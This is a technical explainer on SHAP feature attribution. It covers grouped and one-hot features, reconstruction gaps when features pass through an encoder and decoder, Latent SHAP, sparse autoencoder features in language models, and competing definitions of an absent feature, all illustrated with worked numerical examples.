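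A second experiment used a network that recognises textures such as "banded" and "woven". An explanation by pixels left it unclear whether colour, shape or texture drove the predictions, but an explanation by frequency had clear peaks at the patterns' regular spacing. Neither replaces the other, since a wave pattern extends over the whole image and cannot show which part the model relied on. De Mijolla and colleagues also use learned features, such as the size of a shape, that can be mapped back to the image only approximately.

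### Merging two features changes the third one's attribution

Theorem 1 of the SHAP paper does not determine which of these options to use. For the model $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of 0 for every feature, the output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 for every other coalition. The three features are interchangeable, so each gets an attribution of 1/3.

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ instead share a single switch, the game has two players, the output is 1 only when both are on, and each gets 1/2. The model, the input and the baseline are the same as before, but the third feature's attribution rises from 1/3 to 1/2, while the merged pair's falls from a combined 2/3 to 1/2. Splitting $x_1$ would lower the third feature's attribution. If the data recorded $x_1$ in ten columns that all had to be 1, the product would have twelve factors and the third feature would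 get 1/12.

The reason lies in the joint terms from the first worked example. Any value function is a constant plus a sum of terms, each of which appears only when a particular set of features is present, and the Shapley value splits every term equally among the features in its set. Suppose a term involves $a$ features from a group and $b$ features from outside it. The group's share of that term is

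$$\frac{a}{a+b} \ \text{ with separate switches}, \qquad \frac{1}{1+b} \ \text{ with a shared switch}.$$

The two fractions are equal if $a = 1$ or $b = 0$. Otherwise merging gives the group a smaller share of the term, which lowers its attribution if the term is positive and raises it if the term is negative.

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) apply the Shapley formula to whole groups of features. They prove that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. They need independence because they define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the present features, so a feature in one group can carry information about another group. With a fixed baseline, the first condition is enough, because each function's output then depends only on which features in its own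 group are present.

Grouping greatly reduces the computation. With 50 features in 5 groups, the number of terms in the formula falls by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning or by how strongly they depend on one another. For house prices, one group might hold the number of rooms and the building year, and another the distances to shops and public transport. They add that there is "no gold standard" and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings can be informative.

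They are less tolerant of adding up individual attributions afterwards. They argue that Shapley values are unique, so a sum that differs from the group's value is not a proper Shapley value and there is no reason to prefer it. But this assumes that the groups are the players. If the individual features are treated as the players, the sum is a correct total and the group's value measures something different.

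The Owen value is a compromise that keeps an attribution for each feature but averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive directly after one another. In the product example, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a group, four of the six orders qualify. The third feature arrives last in two of them and each of the others in one, so the attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The group's total is now 1/2, the same as when it is treated as a single player.

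*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) clusters features that depend on one another, then computes Owen values for four tree-based models. The Owen value is one of the unequal weightings of orders from the previous section, so it keeps local accuracy and consistency. It does not preserve symmetry across groups. $x_1$ and $x_3$ contribute equally to every coalition, but one gets 1/4 and the other gets 1/2.

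### One-hot columns and impossible people

The case for merging is stronger when a single fact occupies several columns. Many models cannot take the word "nurse" as input, so analysts replace the occupation column with a set of yes/no columns, one per occupation, and exactly one of them contains a 1. If each column has its own switch, SHAP can turn them on and off independently. The table shows what happens when the explained person is a nurse and the baseline person is a driver.

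| Columns present | Nurse column | Driver column | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 | a driver |
| nurse | 1 | 1 | somebody with two occupations |
| driver | 0 | 0 | somebody with none |
| both | 1 | 0 | a nurse |

The two middle rows describe people who cannot occur in the data. Training never tests the model's outputs for them, but those outputs still affect the attributions.

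Suppose a model adds 6,000 dollars to its salary estimate for senior nurses, and the baseline person is a junior driver. To identify nurses, one version of the model checks only that the nurse column is 1, while a second version also checks that the driver column is 0. Both give the same estimate for every possible person. If each column has its own simplified feature, SHAP assigns 3,000 dollars to the nurse column, 3,000 to seniority and nothing to the driver column in the first version, but 2,000 to each of the three in the second. If the occupation columns share one simplified feature, SHAP assigns 3,000 to occupation and 3,000 to seniority in both versions.

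Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, start from the principle that an explanation should not depend on how the data encode a variable. They prove that Shapley values satisfy this principle for smooth, reversible recodings of a single variable, such as giving age in months instead of years, if the model changes to match. One-hot encoding is also reversible, but the proof doesn't cover it because it changes the number of players. They prove separately that treating all the columns as present or absent together restores the original attributions, both for the category and for the other variable in the model. Adding up the separate columns' attributions, which they describe as a widely adopted practice, generally doesn't restore them.

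The sum of the attributions for a category's encoded columns differs from the category's own attribution even when impossible combinations of features are excluded. Amoukou and colleagues show this using the expected output given the present features, which averages only over combinations that actually occur. In their example, the model has one categorical and three numerical variables, and the category determines the coefficients of a linear formula. For one observation, the sum changed sign depending on the encoding. Over 1,000 new observations, the attribution errors could be very large for almost all of them.

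In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) trained a random forest on four categorical variables from a US census dataset: marital status, type of employer, race and education. They explained the predictions for 5,000 people in two ways, first by adding up the Shapley values of each variable's columns, then by treating those columns as a single feature. The two methods ranked the variables differently in 10% of cases. For one person, education looked important with the first method and unimportant with the second.

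The 10% figure is specific to this dataset, and the researchers say it could be higher or lower elsewhere. They also computed both sets of attributions with the path-dependent variant of Tree SHAP, which they criticise in the same paper for estimating expected outputs poorly. Still, using a shared switch has little downside. It reduces the number of players in the game, and whether it is on or off, the model's input describes a person with exactly one occupation.

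### Binning age and recoding race

A shared switch can restore the original attributions because one-hot encoding loses no information, whereas putting ages into ranges or merging racial categories discards some. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how such recodings affect SHAP. They used XGBoost classifiers to predict from eight features whether a person earned more than $50,000, with 2018 census survey data on 46,144 people in Virginia.

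For age, they compared the raw number with ranges of equal width and with ranges that held about equal numbers of people. With more ranges, age's average attribution grew in size, its average ranking rose, and it was the most important feature for a substantially larger share of people. When five or ten ranges replaced the raw number, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people. Where it had been the most important feature, it frequently dropped three to five places.

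A shift of 20 places in a dataset with eight features is possible only if the ranking counts each one-hot column separately. If many of those columns have attributions close to zero, a feature can pass them with a small change in its own attribution. The drops of three to five places from the top are probably more meaningful, since they involve the features a reader would notice first.

Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each recoding in these experiments, so both the model and its explanation changed. A model given only an age range, such as 30 to 49, has less information about age to use, so a lower attribution may describe that model correctly. The researchers give this difference in information as the likely reason why finer ranges made age more important. The experiments therefore show that an auditor who asks how much age matters can get different answers depending on a routine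 step in preparing the data, but they don't show that SHAP misdescribes a given model.

The race experiments started with four categories (White, Black, Asian and Other), then kept one and merged the other three. Every merger lowered the average attribution of race. Keeping only White separate lowered it slightly but greatly reduced the number of people whose most important feature was race. Keeping only Asian separate reduced both considerably, but among the few people whose most important feature was still race, its average attribution was higher than with four categories.

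Hwang and colleagues measured the importance of race by adding up the attributions of its one-hot columns, a practice that Amoukou and colleagues reject. Going from four categories to two presumably also reduced the number of columns. In the product example, merging two features lowered their total from 2/3 to 1/2 without changing the model, so some of the measured decline in race's importance may come from having fewer columns rather than from losing information. Giving race a single switch in every version would separate the two effects.

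## What happens when the original input cannot be rebuilt

The features a neural network learns usually contain less information than the input they describe. A network that labels faces on 39 attributes, such as smiling or not and young or not, will give the same list of labels to many different photographs. Such an encoder $E$ is *many-to-one*, meaning that some inputs $a \neq b$ have the same code, $E(a) = E(b)$.

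A classifier trained on pixels cannot run on such a list. Computing a value for the coalition "smiling and young" requires a photograph, and many photographs would fit. A decoder $D$ produces one of them. But it always produces the same photograph from the same code, so when several inputs share a code, it can return the original for at most one of them.

### The reconstruction gap

Suppose SHAP's mapping goes through the decoder. It encodes $x$, replaces the switched-off features with baseline ones and decodes the result. With every switch on there is nothing to replace, and the model receives the rebuilt input $\tilde x = D(E(x))$ instead of $x$. Since the attributions always add up to $v(\text{all}) - v(\emptyset)$,

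$$\phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i = v(\text{all}) = f(\tilde x).$$

The explanation therefore misses the output it was supposed to explain by

$$f(x) - \Bigl(\phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i\Bigr) = f(x) - f(\tilde x),$$

which is the *reconstruction gap*. The Shapley formula has still divided a total correctly, but it is the total for a different input.

In the running example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 at (2, 3), and with the baseline (1, 1) the attributions are 2 and 3. Suppose the encoder records $x_1$ only as "above 1, up to 2", and the decoder turns that range into its midpoint, 1.5. The encoder and decoder leave the second feature and the baseline values unchanged.

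| Features present | Output if $h_x$ stores $x$ | Output if $x_1$ is decoded |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| feature 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| feature 2 | 3 | 3 |
| both | 6 | 4.5 |

The attributions become

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1.5-1) + \tfrac12(4.5-3) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(3-1) + \tfrac12(4.5-1.5) = 2.5.$$

The attributions and the base value of 1 add up to 4.5, so the gap is 1.5. Feature 2 loses 0.5 of its attribution even though the decoder returns its value exactly. The model multiplies the two features, so an error in $x_1$ also reduces the contribution of $x_2$ when $x_2$ is added second.

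The attributions can be wrong even when the gap is zero. If the decoder also returned 4 for $x_2$, the rebuilt input (1.5, 4) would have an output of 6, the same as the original. The attributions would then be 1.25 and 3.75, and checking the total would not reveal the error.

### How large the gap can be

The gap depends on how far the rebuilt input is from the original and how much that difference changes the model's output. In the example, the decoder is off by 0.5 and the output changes by 3 for each unit of $x_1$ when $x_2 = 3$, so the gap is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$.

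Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a general version. They cut a network at one of its layers and treat the numbers at that layer as the input to the remaining part. An encoder describes those numbers through a few human-readable concepts, and a decoder rebuilds them. If the remaining part can amplify a change by a factor of at most $L$, then

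$$\text{typical gap} \;\le\; L \times \text{typical reconstruction error},$$

where "typical" means the root mean square over a set of inputs.

In tests on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with five kinds of encoder and between 5 and 50 concepts, the actual gap was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer and about a tenth of it slightly earlier in the network. This was mainly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. A user who knows only the reconstruction error will therefore tend to overestimate the gap. Measuring the gap itself takes one more run of the model, so there is little reason to rely on the bound.

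Most of the gap came from information that the encoder had discarded, so a better decoder would not have helped much. Kůr and colleagues also trained new prediction layers directly on the concepts, free to use them in any way, and these reduced the error by at most about 9%.

The analysis covers three simpler attribution rules, including removing one concept at a time. For a nonlinear model, these rules have a second source of error, because the contributions may not add up even to the model's output on the rebuilt input. Shapley values always add up to that output, so the only error in SHAP's total is the reconstruction gap.

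### Remedies, compared on the example

Several remedies exist, and they give different numbers for the same model and input.

| Treatment | Base value | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Error term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, and do nothing else | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | none | 4.5 |
| Report the gap separately | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Give the error its own switch | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Always add the error back | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | none | 6 |
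| Use $x$ itself when all switches are on | 1 | 1.75 | 3.25 | none | 6 |
| Average over inputs with the same code | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | none | 4.5 |
| Use an exact encoder | 1 | 2 | 3 | none | 6 |

Reporting the gap separately is the simplest option and keeps the full gap visible, but it doesn't correct the other attributions, so feature 2 is still missing 0.5.

Treating the reconstruction error as a separate player corrects the attribution for feature 2. The decoder missed 0.5 of $x_1$, so this third player adds 0.5 to $x_1$ whenever it is present. It receives an attribution of 1 instead of the full 1.5 because part of its effect appears only when $x_2$ is present, and the Shapley value gives half of that part to feature 2. The original attribution of 2 for $x_1$ is now split into 1 for what the code contains and 1 for what it leaves out.

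A related idea is to add the error back to every decoded input. Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, introduced a method called TRIM, which explains a model in terms of transformed features such as frequencies, and they noted that an imperfect inverse may call for this correction. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) writes it out. In the notation used here, the function to explain becomes

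$$f\bigl(D(z) + r\bigr), \qquad r = x - D(E(x)).$$

At the code of $x$, the model now receives exactly $x$. This is ideal for attribution methods that use only the model's slope at that point, the kind the 2021 paper mainly uses. But SHAP also runs the model with features switched off, and $r$ then adds part of $x$ to the baseline. In the example, the input with both features off becomes (1.5, 1) instead of (1, 1), so the base value rises to 1.5.

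Returning the stored $x$ when every switch is on restores local accuracy by changing a single value, $v(\text{all})$. Each feature's attribution uses that value only in the step where the feature joins all the others, and that step has weight $1/M$. The gap is therefore split equally among the features, here 0.75 each, regardless of which one the encoder recorded badly. With 39 facial attributes, each would get 1/39 of the gap, even an attribute that the classifier ignores. Because the total is now correct, the reader can no longer see that anything was missing.

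Storing the original value for each switch separately is much better, where possible. In the example, the switch for $x_1$ would return 2, and the attributions would be 2 and 3 again. Software can do this for words and image segments. But "smiling" has no pixels of its own to store, since a smile also changes the cheeks and the eyes.

Averaging avoids the decoder by setting the value of a full coalition to the model's average output over all inputs with the same code as $x$. If $x_1$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the average of $3x_1$ is 4.5, so the gap in this example stays at 1.5. The value is more meaningful, though, because it now describes a group of possible inputs instead of an artificial one from the decoder. The gaps within the group average to zero, and no other rule that uses only the code has a smaller root-mean-square gap.

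*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) bases its measure of a concept's importance on averages of this kind. It contrasts this with *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), where the user must first learn a function that maps the concepts back to the model's features. The 2019 paper also introduced ConceptSHAP, which applies the Shapley formula to concepts. Its values add up to a score for how well the concepts suffice to recover the right predictions across a dataset, so, unlike SHAP values, they cannot explain why one input got the output it did.

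Calculating an average for each code requires enough examples of that code. Thirty-nine yes/no attributes give about 550 billion possible codes, so even a very large collection of photographs has no examples of most of them.

The last row of the table requires an encoder that loses no information, such as the Fourier transform. Singh and colleagues generated 500 small datasets in which a single random frequency determined the label, trained a network on each, and checked whether attribution methods ranked that frequency first. SHAP missed it in about 4% of cases, and the method they favoured missed it in 0.4%. So SHAP does fairly well at this task when the input can be rebuilt exactly, but few of the features people care about allow that.

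### Splicing features and decoding the result

The method of de Mijolla and colleagues, *semantic Shapley values*, works with exact and approximate decoders alike. To evaluate a coalition $S$, it encodes the explained input $x$ and a second input $b$ from the data, takes the features in $S$ from the first code and the rest from the second, decodes this spliced code and runs the model. The value function is the average over many choices of $b$:

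$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_b\Bigl[f\bigl(D(z_S(x),\, z_{\bar S}(b))\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $z_S(x)$ is the part of the code of $x$ that belongs to $S$, and $z_{\bar S}(b)$ is the remaining part of the code of $b$.

With all features present, $b$ drops out and the value is $f(D(E(x)))$. With none present, it is the model's average output on rebuilt data. The SHAP values sum to the difference between these two values, and an inexact decoder affects both. If it blurs every image and lowers every output by the same amount, the difference doesn't change. The difference is distorted when the decoder's errors are larger for $x$ than for the typical image.

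In the Fourier experiments on CIFAR-10 described in the previous section, the inverse transform is exact, so the attributions add up to the model's output on the real image minus its average output on real images. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling. To reduce it, de Mijolla and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each attribution. They switched the three colour components of each wave pattern on or off together. They did the same with pairs of patterns that carry the same information in a real-valued image, since switching only one of a pair would be meaningless.

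The other experiments use learned decoders. The first uses images of simple white shapes on a black background, generated from five known properties: shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The model is a hand-written rule that sorts the images into six classes by the number of white pixels in the top half. An autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce the encoder's input, had learned features resembling the five properties without being given them.

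Averaged over the dataset, the attributions went mainly to vertical position and size, as they should. For one large shape in the bottom half of its image, vertical position got most of the credit for the lowest class, and size got a negative attribution because a large shape would usually have many white pixels at the top. These results are good evidence that the method can find the right features through an approximate decoder. They don't measure how accurate the attributions are, because the comparison is with what the rule should roughly imply, not with exact Shapley values.

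The second experiment explains a rule that checks whether a handwritten digit contains a closed loop. The digit's identity mattered most, followed by properties such as writing style and stroke thickness. De Mijolla and colleagues acknowledge that the learned features are flawed, since changing stroke thickness also changes the size of the hole, and changing writing style can turn a 7 into a 9. They expect this to corrupt the explanation only slightly, which may be optimistic for a rule with only two outputs. If the decoder closes a narrow opening in a stroke, the output on the rebuilt digit is wrong by the full difference between those two outputs, and no finite $L$ limits the gap.

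For photographs, they explained a network that predicts whether the labellers of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, called a face attractive. They used an image editor instead of an autoencoder, trained to change labelled attributes such as age, hair colour or glasses. These attributes leave out most of a face, so they added one more switch, called "unlabelled". Switching it off means starting from another person's photograph and editing its attributes to match.

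The "unlabelled" switch works much like the separate error term in the table. When it is on, the software starts from the original photograph, and when all the other switches are on too, it has nothing to edit. If the editor then leaves the image almost unchanged, the gap is small. Whatever the labels fail to describe gets its own attribution. For one man whom the network predicted to be attractive, a large part of the prediction went to this term, so readers who saw only the named attributes would have learned little about why.

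Over the whole dataset, gender had the largest influence. De Mijolla and colleagues trace this to the labels, in which women are more than twice as likely as men to be labelled attractive. They checked the ranking by editing one attribute at a time and observing the network's output, which changed more for attributes with larger attributions. They also explained a second network, trained to detect a slightly open mouth, and the "slightly open mouth" attribute received most of the attribution. Both checks use the same image editor as the explanations, so neither would reveal a fault in the editor, such as adding make-up whenever it changes gender.

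### Latent SHAP: estimating the outputs that nobody can compute

An image editor for every attribute of interest is hard to provide. In *Latent SHAP*, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) try to use only an encoder. They argue that SHAP needs an invertible transformation between raw and readable features. SHAP's theorem requires less than that, as an earlier section explained, but there is still a practical problem, because software that stores the original photograph has no photograph of the same person with only the smile removed.

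LIME-style explainers have a way around this, which *bLIMEy* (2019) describes. They can draw raw inputs near $x$, run the model on those and encode them afterwards, so that nobody has to go from a code to an input. SHAP cannot simply copy this, because it needs outputs for particular coalitions, and raw inputs drawn at random will rarely have the right codes. Latent SHAP fills in the missing outputs from inputs whose codes are similar:

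1. Draw a background dataset and encode it.
2. Copy some of the raw features of $x$ into each background example, for many different selections of raw features.
3. Run the model on these mixtures and encode them as well, which gives a library of codes with known outputs.
4. For each coalition of readable features, copy those features from the code of $x$ into each encoded background example.
5. Estimate the output for each of these mixed codes as a weighted average of the outputs in the library, with more weight on similar codes.
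6. Average the estimates for each coalition and fit the additive explanation by weighted regression, as Kernel SHAP does.

For a mixed code $u$ and library entries $b_1, b_2, \dots$, the estimate in step 5 is

$$\hat f(u) = \sum_j w_j\, f(b_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\pi_j}}{\sum_k e^{\pi_k}}, \qquad \pi_j = e^{-\text{dist}(u,\,E(b_j))^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance.

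This removes the decoder, but the attributions then add up to an estimate instead of $f(x)$. With all readable features on, every mixed code equals $E(x)$, so the value is $\hat f(E(x))$, an average over many inputs.

The printed formula also varies the weights little. The similarity $\pi_j$ lies between 0 and 1, so an exact match gets only $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of a completely dissimilar entry. Suppose the library has one exact match with an output of 6 and one completely dissimilar entry with an output of 1. The estimate is about 4.7. With 99 such dissimilar entries, it is about 1.1. The software used in the experiments may scale the similarities differently, but an implementation that follows the formula would pull every estimate towards the overall average and make the attributions too small.

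The first test would not have detected this. Bitton and colleagues drew 1,000 examples with eight correlated features and trained a logistic regression on half of the examples to predict whether the first four features sum to more than the last four. The encoder was principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses the eight features as eight weighted sums. PCA is exactly invertible when all its components are kept, so they could run ordinary Kernel SHAP through the inverse and use the result as the correct answer.

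They compared the two sets of attributions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when all attributions have the right proportions. With 200 background examples, the mean over 500 test cases was 0.93. They then added random noise to the encoder's output. With noise of up to 15% of each feature's standard deviation and more than 100 background examples, the mean was between 0.9 and 0.78, and it fell further with more noise. Computing SHAP values for the raw features and then applying PCA to those values did very poorly. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so attributions at a tenth of their proper size would still score 1.

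The task was also easy for this method. A logistic regression is a weighted sum followed by a smooth curve, and PCA is linear, so the output changes steadily in one direction across the space of codes. Averaging over neighbours preserves that direction well. A model with strong interactions would be harder, since averaging can smooth an interaction away. Without the noise, PCA also gives every input its own code, so the test leaves out the case Latent SHAP was designed for, where several inputs share a code. The test would have been closer to the intended use if it had dropped some components before running Latent SHAP but still computed the correct answer with all of them.

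The second test has a many-to-one encoder but no correct answer to compare with. Like de Mijolla and colleagues, Bitton and colleagues explained an attractiveness classifier for CelebA. Their encoder was a second network that predicted the other 39 labelled attributes with an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances false alarms and misses) of 82.7%, so some of the codes were wrong.

They judged the explanations easier to understand than a heat map of pixels, which is surely true, and found them consistent with the labels, since heavy make-up counted in favour of attractiveness and being male counted against it. But those correlations are in the dataset, so a method that estimates missing outputs from similar photographs could reproduce them even if the classifier ignored make-up and reacted to something that tends to go with it. One can check this by changing the make-up with an image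 editor and running the classifier again, but not with an encoder alone.

The attributions also depended on the background dataset. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" ranked seventh in importance, with an attribution of −0.04, when 50 background examples were used, but fell out of the top nine with 150. Together the two tests suggest that Latent SHAP gets the proportions roughly right when the model is close to linear and the encoder is accurate, but they don't show that it works for the image classifiers that motivated it.

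### Sparse autoencoders in language models

The same problem has come up in research on language models, where a *sparse autoencoder* represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. People can often say what a feature responds to, but the decoder rebuilds the activations only approximately.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that the autoencoders they trained on a small model, Pythia-70M, missed between 1% and 15% of the variance in the model's internal activations. They included these errors in the explanation separately from the named features, though they measured influence with gradients instead of Shapley values. When they removed the errors from the main pathway between the model's layers, the model became much worse at matching verbs to subjects.

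In the ResNet-50 results, by contrast, most of the reconstruction error hardly affected the output. One likely reason is that Kůr and colleagues rebuilt a single late layer, whereas errors in many layers of a language model can accumulate. Either way, a small share of missing variance does not show that the gap is small.

*MinShap* (2026) proposes a value function for these features that sets the switched-off ones to zero, decodes the rest and passes the result to the remaining layers. When every feature is on, the function returns the output on the rebuilt activations, so here too the total excludes the gap between that output and the original one.

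One can also avoid the decoder by explaining a different model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained small classifiers (probes) to predict from the autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small whether a film review is positive. A probe takes these features as its input, so SHAP can explain it without rebuilding the original input. But SHAP then explains the probe, and the language model may use the same features differently.

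To find out, they changed one feature at a time, decoded the result, and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. They compared each of these runs with one that encoded and decoded the activations without changing any feature, so that both included reconstruction error. Across 116 features, the size of a feature's average SHAP value had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of its effect, depending on the probe. The sign of the average SHAP value had no detectable relation to the direction of the effect.

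For the linear probe, the result about signs is weak evidence about SHAP. A feature's SHAP value, averaged over many reviews, equals its weight times the difference between its mean in the explained reviews and its mean in the background. Both are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly noise and its sign is nearly random. The weights themselves had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect.

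Attributions for single reviews are a fairer test, but they did only slightly better. Among the features active in a review, their correlation with the signed effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one. These results cover only one small model, one layer and one task, but they suggest that explaining a probe is a poor substitute for explaining the language model, even though the probe's attributions add up exactly.

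Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited reviews so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one sentiment word in a sentence, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. There may also be a simpler reason. Most of these features are zero in most reviews, so a feature that the deletion reduces to zero is close to its baseline value, and SHAP has almost no difference to attribute to it.

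## What it means for a feature to be absent

Most models cannot run on an input with blanks, so the value of a coalition depends on how one defines absence.

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. Some methods set absent features to zero, some average over many possible values, and some train a separate model for every set of features. The Shapley formula works with any of these approaches, because the way a method removes features is independent of the rule for dividing credit. According to the paper, a coalition's value must not depend on the original values of the absent features. For most methods, the value of the coalition containing every feature must also equal the model's output, which is the condition $v(\text{all}) = f(x)$ that local accuracy needs.

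### From a conditional expectation to a single average input

Lundberg and Lee start from one definition of absence and simplify it twice. In the notation used here, with $X$ for a random input from the data and $\bar S$ for the absent features, Equations 9 to 12 of the SHAP paper are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(h_x(z')) &= \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] && (9)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] && (10)\\
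&\approx \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] && (11)\\
&\approx f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]) && (12)
\end{aligned}
$$

Equation 9 defines a coalition's value as the model's average output over inputs that share the present feature values. If a person's age of 19 is present and their occupation is absent, the value is the model's average output for 19-year-olds. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, justify using this average, the conditional expectation, because it has the smallest expected squared error of all guesses at $f(x)$ that use only the present features.

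Equation 10 adds no new assumptions. It restates the same average as a procedure that keeps the values of the present features and fills in the absent ones with values that occur alongside them.

Equation 11 assumes that the absent features are independent of the present ones. The occupation can therefore come from a person of any age in the data, so the model may have to estimate the salary of a 19-year-old surgeon.

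Equation 12 assumes that the model is linear. For a linear model, the average output equals the output on the average input, so one run with mean values can replace many runs.

A small example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows where each assumption fails. Two binary features are always equal, so the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), each half of the time. The model is the product $x_1 x_2$, and the explained input is (1, 1).

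| Features present | Equation 10 | Equation 11 | Equation 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| feature 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When feature 1 is present, feature 2 must also be 1, but Equation 11 sets it to 0 half the time. When no features are present, Equation 12 evaluates the model at (0.5, 0.5), an input that binary features can't produce. The result is 0.25, although the model's average output is 0.5.

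Sundararajan and Najmi use the example to distinguish two meanings of "independent". Equation 11 ignores any dependence between present and absent features but keeps the dependence among the absent ones, as Kernel SHAP does when it copies their values from the same row of data. Quantitative Input Influence, an older method, draws each absent feature separately, so for the empty coalition it would also run the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and its base value would be 0.25.

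For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$ and intercept $b$, Equation 12 follows exactly from Equation 11, and the attributions are $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Lundberg and Lee give the base value as $b$, while Aas and colleagues give it as $b + \sum_j w_j \mathbb{E}[X_j]$. Local accuracy requires the second value, which equals $b$ only when the terms $w_j \mathbb{E}[X_j]$ sum to zero.

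### Four definitions tested on one example

Most of the debate about SHAP concerns four definitions of absence:

- *A fixed baseline.* Absent features take their values from one chosen input $r$, so $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. Equation 12 is the special case in which $r$ is the average input.
- *The marginal value function.* Absent features take values from the data regardless of the present ones, as in Equation 11. Many papers call this form interventional.
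- *The conditional value function.* Absent features take values that occur together with the present ones, as in Equation 10. Many papers call this form observational.
- *Retraining.* The value is the output $f_S(x_S)$ of a separate model $f_S$ that has only ever seen the features in $S$. Lundberg and Lee trace this approach to Shapley regression values, an older method for linear models with correlated features. It needs $2^M$ models, and it describes what a learning procedure can do without a feature as much as what one model does with it.

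*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same two always-equal features, but with the model $f = x_1$, which ignores the second feature. The output at (1, 1) is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' attributions sum to 0.5 in both the marginal and conditional forms.

Their example becomes more revealing with one alteration that is not in their paper. Suppose a second model gives the same outputs except at (1, 0), where it adds 10 and returns 11. That input never occurs, so the two models make the same prediction for every real case. The values of the coalitions are:

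| Features present | Marginal, $f = x_1$ | Conditional, $f = x_1$ | Marginal, altered | Conditional, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 6 is the average of 11 and 1, because the marginal form keeps $x_1 = 1$ and sets $x_2$ to 0 half of the time. For the altered model it gives

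$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(6 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 6) = -2.5.$$

The next table adds the other two definitions, with (0, 0) as the fixed baseline and with retrained models that learn the target perfectly.

| Definition of absence | Attributions for $f = x_1$ | Attributions for the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 6 and −5 |
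| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 3 and −2.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Retraining | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Under the first two definitions, a feature that the model doesn't use gets no credit, but the attributions depend on an output that no real case produces. Under the last two, the attributions don't depend on that output, but a feature that the model doesn't use gets half the credit. Each side in the dispute considers one of these results disqualifying.

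### Whether an unused feature should get credit

Sundararajan and Najmi object to attributing predictions to features the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness audit, a protected feature the model doesn't use could receive a large attribution, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

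Another of their examples shows that the sign can mislead too. The model is $100x + y$, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1, but the conditional attribution of $y$ is about +16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). This is because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so learning that $y$ is 0 reveals that the output is high. The marginal attributions are −0.67 and +0.33, which match the effect of $y$ in the model.

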